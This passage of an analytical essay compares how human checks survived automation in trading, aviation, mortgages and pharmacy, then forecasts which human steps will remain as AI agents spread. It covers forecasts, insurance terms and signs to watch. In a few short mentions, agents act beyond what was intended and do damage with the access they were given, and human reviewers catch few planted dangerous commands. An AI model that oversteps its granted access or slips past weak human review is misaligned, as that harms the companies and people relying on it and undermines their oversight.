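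The Chicago exchanges still relied on open outcry in 1998, according to InvestmentNews' *Pits Are Now the Pits*. No rival took their main contracts the way DTB had taken LIFFE's, and they kept their pits much longer. When CME Group closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, those pits handled about 1% of its futures volume. Weaker competition seems to have let floor trading last about fifteen years longer, but most of the floor traders still lost their work.

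Some people still work on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Market makers there oversee the opening and closing auctions and can step in when orders are badly out of balance, and brokers handle large orders near the close. The exchange closed the floor for two months in the spring of 2020 because of COVID-19, and trading continued by computer. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Rösch studied the closure and found that trading costs and pricing errors rose without the floor, most of all around the auctions. The people who stayed were still useful, mainly at the few moments a day that are hardest to automate.

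### The checks that came afterwards

A broker in a trading pit did the work of matching buyers with sellers, but might also have questioned an absurd order. Electronic markets lost that informal check, and regulators began to replace it only after accidents.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. From 2013, they replaced these pauses with price bands outside which no trade can take place.

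In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also adopted the Market Access Rule. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above a preset financial limit, before they reach the market. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. A person therefore keeps the authority, but software does most of the checking because orders arrive too fast for anyone to read.

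The rule was already in force when the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review. An obsolete program on that server then turned 212 customer orders into millions of unwanted ones.

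Knight had people watching, but they had poor tools. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The screen that tracked the firm's positions raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

Exchanges cancelled only a few of the trades, so Knight bore nearly the whole loss, and its share of the harm (*b* in the earlier rule for when a company drops a check) was close to 1. An hour's review by a second technician might have cost $100, which would have been worth paying to avoid even a one-in-a-million chance of losing $460 million. Knight's case shows that a company may bear the whole loss and still not notice that it needs a check.

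In 2014 the SEC adopted another rule that requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their technology and report failures. It does not cover brokers such as Knight.

### The third seat in the cockpit

Airlines had good reason to cut crews, but for decades rules and unions made them larger. In April 1948 American regulators required a flight engineer, who looks after engines and other systems, on four-engine airliners above 80,000 pounds. FAA World (1981), the staff magazine of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the rule as partly a response to political pressure after a series of crashes. Lack of an engineer had not caused any of the crashes, and the rule did not cover the 73,000-pound aircraft involved in most of them. One airliner it covered had no engineer's station, so the engineer had to sit in a spare seat out of reach of the controls.

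When jets arrived, the pilots' union insisted that a pilot fill the third cockpit seat, but flight engineers had their own union. Several airlines avoided strikes by carrying both a third pilot and a flight engineer. The fourth crew member drew full pay but had no meaningful duties. Organised resistance can therefore keep a person in place even when that person checks nothing.

Manufacturers meanwhile designed jets for two pilots, with instruments that did much of the flight engineer's monitoring. By 1980 these jets accounted for 42% of US airlines' scheduled passenger departures. United Airlines nevertheless flew the two-pilot Boeing 737 with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

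The dispute ended that year. The government agreed to appoint a task force in a deal that averted a walkout (*The Christian Science Monitor*, *For the record (4)*). The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two people could safely fly the new jets and that safety did not justify a third. The union accepted this conclusion.

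McLucas and his colleagues pointed out that US airlines had flown more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if two-person crews made 42% of those flights, or about 1.7 million, a fatal accident rate of one in a million would still have given them about an 18% chance of having no fatal accidents that year. The task force also relied on cockpit visits, simulator sessions, expert studies and ten days of hearings. Unlike a purchasing department, an airline that wanted to drop the engineer had to wait for an outside body to examine the question.

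### Why two pilots remain

Aircraft makers have since proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated".

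Most of the problem with having one pilot fly alone is that nobody checks that pilot's work. In one simulator scenario, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that covered all the checks.

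A second pilot can also take over if the first becomes incapacitated. A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice the incapacitation, and existing sensors are less reliable at detecting it. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, everyone has 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask, and a sleeping pilot has to wake up first.

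Accident figures show how much a second pilot matters. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American data for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses, so the difference in safety between flights with one pilot and those with two might be smaller today.

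Europe already allows a single pilot on some small commercial aircraft, partly because an accident would kill fewer people. The United States tightened its rules in September 2026, when the FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets designed for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The FAA found that these jets, flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations approved for single-pilot flying. Because this compares aircraft types rather than crew sizes, it mainly supports matching the number of pilots to the cockpit's design. The FAA also found falsified records of pilots' checks.

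Airlines are under severe cost pressure, but the two-pilot rule limits its effect on crew size. Suppose an extra pilot costs $300 an hour on a ten-hour flight with 300 passengers. Removing that pilot would save $10 a passenger, which could win some customers if only one airline did it. The rule prevents any airline from gaining this advantage, whereas the two rival companies in the earlier example had no such binding rule. Rutten, Zon and Roelen also expect little saving from the sleeping-pilot scheme unless regulators lengthen the permitted working day, and they found no sign of that.

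Pilots have also resisted, and IFALPA, an international federation of pilots' unions, doubts that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. It has jobs to protect, but the commissioned research supports its view of present technology. EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" systems for two-pilot flights first and to reconsider smaller crews only if data from those flights prove a safety benefit.

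### Mortgages: routine cases and exceptions

A mortgage underwriter decides whether a borrower is likely to repay. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed American companies that buy home loans from lenders, each launched software to make that judgment. The companies competed for lenders' business, and lenders competed for borrowers who wanted a quick answer.

In a 2002 paper, Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn compared the software with human underwriters on about 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought in 1993 and 1994. The underwriters had rated about 52% of the loans acceptable. The software accepted 87% and referred the other 13% to a person. It also predicted defaults more accurately than the underwriters did. The comparison came from Freddie Mac, which owned the software. The loans were made under special programmes for borrowers on lower incomes, so the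 split elsewhere would have been different.

In this example of bounded autonomy, people also kept a less visible task. The software evaluated the figures that a lender typed in, but somebody at the lender still had to check them against pay slips and bank statements.

In the 2000s many lenders stopped verifying income for some loans and let borrowers state it themselves. A lender that sold a loan passed on most of the losses, unless the buyer later found a breach of contract and forced the lender to buy the loan back. Accurate underwriting software does not protect against a falsely stated income. Many of the worst loans went to investors other than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, however, so automated underwriting should not be blamed for the financial crisis. When a permit office or a purchasing department automates a judgment, it becomes more important that someone verifies the facts behind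 it.

### Pharmacists: a licence that outlasted the task

Machines have counted and packed pills in large pharmacies since the 1990s. In 2011 the University of California, San Francisco, reported that its hospital's new robots had prepared 350,000 doses without an error. Yet the number of pharmacists in the United States rose from about 210,000 in 2000 to roughly 330,000 in 2023, partly because an ageing population was taking more medicines.

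Pharmacists survived automation even though trained technicians were about as accurate in the final check of a packed prescription. A 2011 review by Alex Adams and colleagues found that technicians checked prescriptions correctly 99.6% of the time, against 99.3% for pharmacists. State laws generally still required a pharmacist's approval, and professional bodies defended the requirement. The requirement also has a sound medical reason, because a pharmacist is meant to judge whether the prescription suits the patient, which a pill-counting machine cannot do.

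How well they do this varies. In 2013 a doctor at the same San Francisco hospital meant to order one antibiotic tablet for a teenager, but entered the dose as an amount per kilogram of body weight, so the order became 38½ tablets. The doctor and a pharmacist both dismissed computer warnings, the robot packed what the order specified, and a nurse gave the boy the tablets. He had a seizure but survived.

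Three years later, *Chicago Tribune* reporters took prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs to 255 pharmacies, and 52% sold the drugs without mentioning the risk. Pharmacists at large chains blamed targets that left them too little time, which would fit the argument that competition leads to nominal approval. But independent pharmacies failed the test 72% of the time, compared with 30% at the chain Walgreens, so time pressure at the chains can't be the whole explanation.

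### What decided each outcome

| | Trading floors | Cockpits | Mortgage underwriting | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Very strong once firms could trade remotely | Strong, but airlines can't compete by flying with one pilot | Strong among lenders | Strong, but no pharmacy can drop the pharmacist |
| Who bore the loss | Mostly the trading firm | Passengers and crew, then the airline | Mostly the buyer of the loan | The patient |
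| Could errors be undone? | Seldom | No | Partly, if the lender bought the loan back | Often not |
| Rule requiring a person | None for matching orders | Two pilots on large airliners | None for the credit judgment | A licensed pharmacist |
| Organised resistance | Members owned LIFFE but had no hold over DTB | Strong; it delayed the loss of the third seat | Weak | Strong |

People kept their roles where a rule required every competitor to use them. Without such a rule, resistance only delayed the change, as at United. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of the rule from the danger of the work, because lawmakers tend to require licences where mistakes kill people. Private purchasing mostly has no such rule, so it looks more like trading or mortgages than flying.

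These machines differed from AI agents in one important way, which is that each did a single fixed task. DTB's computer could match orders but couldn't persuade a bank to join, and the mortgage software couldn't telephone an employer about a suspicious pay slip. People kept doing whatever the machine couldn't, often for decades, until somebody built another machine for it. A general agent can collect the pump quotes, compare them with the drawings, write to the supplier and then start on the permit application. The exceptions that kept underwriters in work may therefore protect people for a much shorter time.

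An agent that handles several steps can also carry a mistake from one to the next. If it does both the buying and the permits, it could repeat a wrong assumption about the solvent in every document, whereas a separate person or program handling the permits may notice the error.

That same generality should slow the adoption of agents wherever a regulator demands proof. Engineers can test an order-matching program or an autopilot against a defined list of tasks, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that decides for itself what to do next. EASA has so far refused to let even much narrower systems replace the second pilot.

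## Forecasts, and the sectors likely to keep human steps

Gartner (2025) made the boldest dated forecast about purchasing. In October of that year it predicted that AI agents would "intermediate" 90% of buying between businesses by 2028 and handle more than $15 trillion of spending. Its announcement didn't define "intermediate". A purchase would presumably count if the solvent company's agent collected the pump quotes and the head of purchasing still studied them and signed the order, so the forecast could come true without the removal of any human checks.

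The forecast that agents will intermediate 90% of purchases in 2028 also fits poorly with Gartner's other forecasts. Gartner earlier predicted that 40% of purchasing departments would have at least one AI agent by 2028. Gartner (2026) expects 60% of companies that use supply chain software to have adopted its agent features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. If only 40% of purchasing departments have agents in 2028, those departments would have to do nearly all the buying to reach 90%, or the figure would have to include sellers' agents.

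Forrester, a rival research firm, is more cautious about what agents will do alone. In its October 2026 predictions for 2027, it expects agents to influence 75% of business purchase decisions, but truly autonomous buying to stay concentrated in frequent, low-risk, repeatable purchases. It also predicts that buyers will double their conversations with people, because they will want someone to confirm what the AI recommended. Forrester advises sales and marketing departments, which would welcome that last prediction.

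Forecasts about supply chains have a similar problem of definition. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2030 half of the software that links several supply chain functions would use agents to execute decisions autonomously. That forecast is about what the products can do, and customers may give them less freedom. Gartner (2026) predicts that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031, though it advises them to fully automate only low-risk decisions for now. Those disruptions could account for a small share of the losses. If a company had 90 late parcels a year costing $500 each and ten factory stoppages costing $200,000 each, software that dealt with 60 of the parcels would resolve 60% of the disruptions but only about 1.5% of the losses.

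IDC, a third research firm, predicts that 60% of the world's 2,000 largest companies will run most of their business processes "AI-first" by 2029, leaving operations and decisions to agents, according to IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026). IDC found in a survey that 95% of enterprises had agents in an average of 11 live workflows by July 2026. Yet it estimates that only 14% of the largest companies can continuously verify their agents' decisions. It expects 70% to be able to do so by 2028.

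None of these forecasts has come due. All three firms sell advice to companies that are deciding what to do about agents, so predicting rapid change also promotes their services. In October 2025, Gartner also predicted that legal claims over deaths caused by AI would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026. Nobody keeps an official count, so it may never be clear whether that prediction was right.

### Forecasts of failure

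In June 2025, Gartner (2025) also forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents had a real one. It also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. The two forecasts are compatible, since a company that cancels four of its ten projects still has six. But the 15% forecast will be very hard to check because nobody counts work decisions.

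A later forecast bears more directly on human checks. Gartner (2026) predicted in May that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents after accidents exposed gaps in their controls. Demotion could mean a return from bounded autonomy to case-by-case approval, as happened at Amazon and Replit. The 40% looks high as a share of all enterprises, because only those with autonomous agents can demote them, and only 15% of the managers in Gartner's 2025 survey were at least considering fully autonomous agents.

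Gartner's Shiva Varma warns that human approval can degrade under time pressure and fatigue and create "a false sense of safety".

There are far fewer forecasts about permits. IT-Online's *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions* (2026) reports Gartner's forecast that more than 10 billion agents will "clog public services" with applications and claims by the end of 2030. Gartner recommends that governments improve their systems for verifying who is applying. It does not forecast when software will start making the decisions, which would be the most relevant forecast here.

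### General forecasts of AI

General AI forecasts contain even less about purchase orders. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that warns about the risks of advanced AI, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems surpass people at nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2027, and the United States and China then set up special zones where a robot economy can grow without the usual red tape. The zones are relevant here because each government removes human steps out of fear of the other.

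The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict and does not sell AI agents. In 2025, the median expert on its panel expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from roughly 4% in late 2024. "Assist" includes drafting, so the forecast could be exactly right and a person could still approve every order.

At the other extreme, Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading AI companies expect to finish handing over their own research and development to AI, including the decisions, between 2027 and 2028. These companies raise money on such expectations, and the work they describe happens on their own computers, where no permit officer has to approve it.

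### Eight sectors

Differences between sectors will probably affect which human steps remain more than the date when capable AI arrives. An agent able to release software in 2028 would also be able to draft a reactor licence, but its employer would face quite different costs and rules in the two cases.

| Sector | Pressure for speed | Who bears the loss | Can errors be undone? | Legal need for a person | Does a human queue outside the company set the pace? |
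|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Very strong | The company and its users | Usually, within minutes | Almost none | No |
| Retail supply | Strong, but the savings are small | Mostly the retailer | Mostly, by returning or reselling goods | None for private purchases | Sometimes, at suppliers |
| Construction | Strong, because idle crews and loans cost money | Builder and insurer, later the occupants | Seldom, once built | Engineer's seal, permits and inspections | Yes, at the permit office |
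| Energy and environmental permits | Strong for developers, growing for agencies | Neighbours and wildlife; the developer if a court cancels the permit | Often not | The agency must evaluate the project | Yes, at the agency |
| Drugs | Very strong while a patent is running | Patients, then the company | Not for a patient already harmed | Named signers and the regulator's approval | Yes, at the regulator |
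| Nuclear power | Growing | Operators and their shared insurance up to a legal cap, then the public | No | Sworn applications and licensed operators | Yes, at the regulator |
| Aviation | Strong on cost | Passengers and crew, then the airline | No | Licensed pilots and mechanics | Partly, for new designs |
| Defence purchasing | Very strong in war, weaker in peace | Taxpayers and soldiers | Sometimes, at a price | A contracting officer | Sometimes, through protests or busy factories |

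These sectors differ more in whether a mistake can be undone and whether the law requires a person than in how much speed matters. A drug maker can lose more from a day's delay than most software companies.

The next table gives the author's estimates. Each is the probability that, by the end of 2030, AI agents will take the named step in at least half of routine cases at large American and European organisations, without a person looking at each case first. Programs that only follow fixed rules, such as the US military's tool for ordering spare parts, don't count.

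| Sector and routine case | Labour in 2030 | Check in 2030 | Authority in 2030 | Author's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: releasing a small change | AI | Mostly AI | Human | 80% |
| Retail supply: reordering stock or renewing a small contract | AI | Mostly AI, with people on exceptions | Human | 65% |
| Construction: ordering standard materials | Shared | Human | Human | 30% |
| Defence purchasing: ordering catalogue spare parts | Mostly AI | Shared | Human | 30% |
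| Drugs: reporting a minor side effect | Mostly AI | Human, partly by sampling | Human | 25% |
| Energy and environmental permits: deciding on a small standard project | Mostly AI | Human, often hurried | Human | 10% |
| Nuclear power: applying for a small licence change | Shared | Human | Human | 3% |
| Aviation: returning an aircraft to service after routine maintenance | Human | Human | Human | 2% |

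People keep the authority in every row. Even where nobody reads the orders, a manager sets the agent's limits and the company is responsible for the purchases. Readers therefore can't use the authority column to tell a safe arrangement from a careless one.

### Software and nuclear power

The 80% forecast for software is the product of three guesses. The first is a 95% chance that agents will be reliable enough to release small changes, which they nearly are already. The second is perhaps a 90% chance that, if they are, most large companies will let them do so without a person reading the changes. At the company that asked its engineers for twice the output, about a third of code changes had no human reviewer by April 2026, after less than a year. The third is a 94% chance that no accident, law or insurer makes people start reading small changes again before 2031.

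Gartner is less confident about IT operations, a broader task. It predicts that 50% of organisations will use agents with minimal human involvement in IT operations by 2030, up from nearly 0% in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (2026). The work includes diagnosing and repairing failures, where a wrong guess can make things worse, so it is much harder to leave to an agent than a small change that staff can roll back in minutes.

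There is perhaps a 3% chance that nuclear operators will file applications that no responsible person has examined. American and European regulators would first have to accept such applications, which might have a 10% chance of happening by 2030. If they did, there is perhaps a 30% chance that operators would want to file them.

The 30% is low because an operator gains so little by skipping the check. Operators plan most licence changes months ahead, and an engineer can read the application while the reactor runs, so the review doesn't usually interrupt generation. If the review takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000. A large reactor produces about 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $1.2 million at $50 each, so a mistake that led the regulator to shut it for a month would cost $36 million. The review pays for itself if it prevents one such shutdown in 9,000 applications.

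Agents can assemble much of a nuclear permit application. The forecast is only that somebody will still examine it, and engineers who no longer write such applications may well be worse at examining them than today's engineers.

### The other six

Retail supply ranks next after software because Walmart already agrees some replenishment terms without human approval, no law prevents this, and the retailer bears most of the losses from its own mistakes. It scores lower than software because the savings are modest and most companies have automated very little so far. Human buyers will probably still handle contracts with suppliers that a shop can't easily replace, such as its main milk supplier.

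A construction company could already let an agent order timber and screws. But many contractors are small, and someone on site has to notice when the last delivery hasn't been used. Engineers must personally supervise the drawings they seal, so their check should last longer than the buyer's.

Defence purchasing could keep its human steps or lose them. Automated systems already place many small orders for spare parts under fixed rules, so using an AI agent would be a small change, but a contracting officer has to take responsibility for the order and a losing supplier may protest. For weapons and other large systems, AI could do most of the work of comparing bids while officials still check the results and keep the authority to decide.

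In the drug industry, people will probably do little of the first drafting by 2030. Companies handle so many reports of minor side effects that they have good reason to read only a sample. A doctor would still assess the serious ones. The electronic signature rule keeps authority with a named person.

Human checks in permit offices may become mostly nominal. Officials will probably still make the decisions, for legal reasons and because a mayor or minister wants someone to be accountable. But a deadline of a few weeks leaves them little time to disagree with an assessment that AI has written. The 10% forecast covers only cases that no person looks at. It is much more likely, perhaps 60%, that officers will spend half as long on each routine file as they do now.

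In aviation, a licensed mechanic has to inspect the aircraft and sign for the work. An agent can order the parts and fill in the record, but it can't do the physical side of the maintenance or the inspection, such as checking by hand for a loose bolt.

### If governments drop the rules

The low numbers in the table depend heavily on law, and a government can change a law much faster than thousands of companies can change their habits. For example, one statute could remove the human signature from every reactor application in a country, whereas each retailer has to decide for itself to trust an agent.

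Governments also have a motive to remove human steps. If China were approving and building power plants for its data centres in half the time, an American president could present permit officers as a threat to national security. The United States has already begun to cut back its procedures, with an 18-month limit on reactor reviews, 28-day environmental statements and purchasing rules that expire unless renewed. The volume of applications could also lead offices to drop human steps, even without a foreign rival. If agents flood public services as Gartner predicts, an office that gets five times as many applications with the same staff will either build a huge backlog or stop reading most of them.

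If a major government exempted whole classes of projects from human review, the author's estimates would rise to about 40% for permits, 60% for defence purchasing and 15% for nuclear power. The nuclear estimate would rise least because the operator would still want its own engineers to read the file. But so far governments have mostly kept officials in charge of decisions and shortened the time they have to decide, which weakens human review but would not count towards any of these forecasts.

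### What insurers will cover

A large loss could slow the removal of human steps, and how much depends partly on who pays for it. American insurers began to rewrite their terms in 2026. In January the ISO unit of the data company Verisk, which drafts the standard wording most of them use, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. CG 35 08 removes coverage for injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

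Suppose the solvent company's agent picks a pump with the wrong seal, and the leak injures a neighbour. General liability insurance would normally cover the claim. Under a policy with the broadest exclusion, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI and refuse to pay. A court might then have to decide whether the real cause was the engineer's failure to read the quote.

Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions available to them. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, probably in preparation for adopting them. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have all sought permission to exclude AI claims. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its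 exclusion.

Cyber insurers, by contrast, were generally clarifying how existing policies treat AI in August 2026 instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). These policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, but an agent can do great damage with access that its owner gave it on purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* argues that cover therefore becomes less likely as agents gain autonomy, and warns that a $5 million policy may cap AI claims at $500,000. *When AI Goes Rogue* (December 2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, concluded that if one company's agent harms another company, the victim's cyber policy might well pay, but the operator's own policy would not automatically cover its liability.

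Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (interview reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She and the cyber insurers could both be right, because they may be talking about different kinds of policy.

Some specialists do insure an agent's business mistakes. The brokerage Founder Shield can, for a price, extend cover to an AI that orders too much stock, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests the model and examines the client's risk management before offering cover. One property company tried to insure its agent as a regular employee but had to buy a special policy instead.

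These terms affect whether a human check saves a company money. Suppose that reading an agent's riskiest orders costs $3,000 a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 million loss. A fully insured company gains almost nothing by reading them until its premium rises. If the insurer pays only $500,000 of the loss, the company bears the other $4.5 million, an expected cost of $4,500 a year, so reading the orders saves it money. But a company with only $1 million to lose has an expected cost of $1,000 a year, so it will skip the reading, and if the loss occurs, its victims will go largely uncompensated.

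### If a large loss comes first

The worst case for insurers is the same mistake at many companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once. If an update to one popular model made purchasing agents at 5,000 companies accept a fraudulent change of bank details in the same week, insurers would probably exclude such losses at the next renewal, and banks and auditors might demand a human signature on every payment.

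After a loss like that, the author's estimate for retail supply would fall from 65% to about 35%. The estimate for software would fall less, to perhaps 65%, because most releases don't move money and companies could respond by slowing rollouts.

Even then, the new checks might be automatic, like those that regulators required after the share-price crash of 2010. Insurers also seem to be moving towards automatic checks. IDC predicts that by 2028 large companies without a "kill switch" for their agents will pay 25% more for liability insurance, and Gartner expects that by 2030 insurers will drive the control of AI more than regulators do. None of the reported terms requires a person to approve each purchase. Insurers that require spending limits, records and a kill switch are asking for well-run bounded autonomy, and could make it more widely accepted.

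### Signs that would change the forecast

| Sign | Latest reading | Reading that would change the author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest purchase an agent may make alone | Hundreds of thousands of dollars at some customers, according to one vendor | A large listed company confirms $1 million: retail supply rises to 80% |
| Purchasing executives who have fully defined when AI may act alone | 18% in spring 2026, from the Gartner survey in IT-Online | Still below 25% in 2028: retail supply falls to 50% |
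| Permits issued with no reviewer | Almost only rooftop solar | A large city issues a tenth of its other building permits this way: permits rise to 30% |
| Applications to a nuclear regulator with no responsible human signer | None known | A regulator accepts one: nuclear power rises to 10% |
| Insurance that requires human approval of an agent's purchases | None reported | A major insurer requires it above a set amount: retail supply falls to 50% |
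| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | 13.6% in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands | Above 80% in several purchasing departments: retail supply falls to 55%, because the check would be worth its cost |

The first sign is easy to misread, because a company may give its agent a $1 million limit and find that it never spends more than $300 at a time. A better measure would be the share of total spending that agents commit without human review, which companies could calculate from their purchasing records.

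Permits also need a second measurement, the median time an officer spends on an approved application. If that time fell from half an hour to thirty seconds, most of the human check would be gone, even though the official count of permits issued without a reviewer would still be zero.
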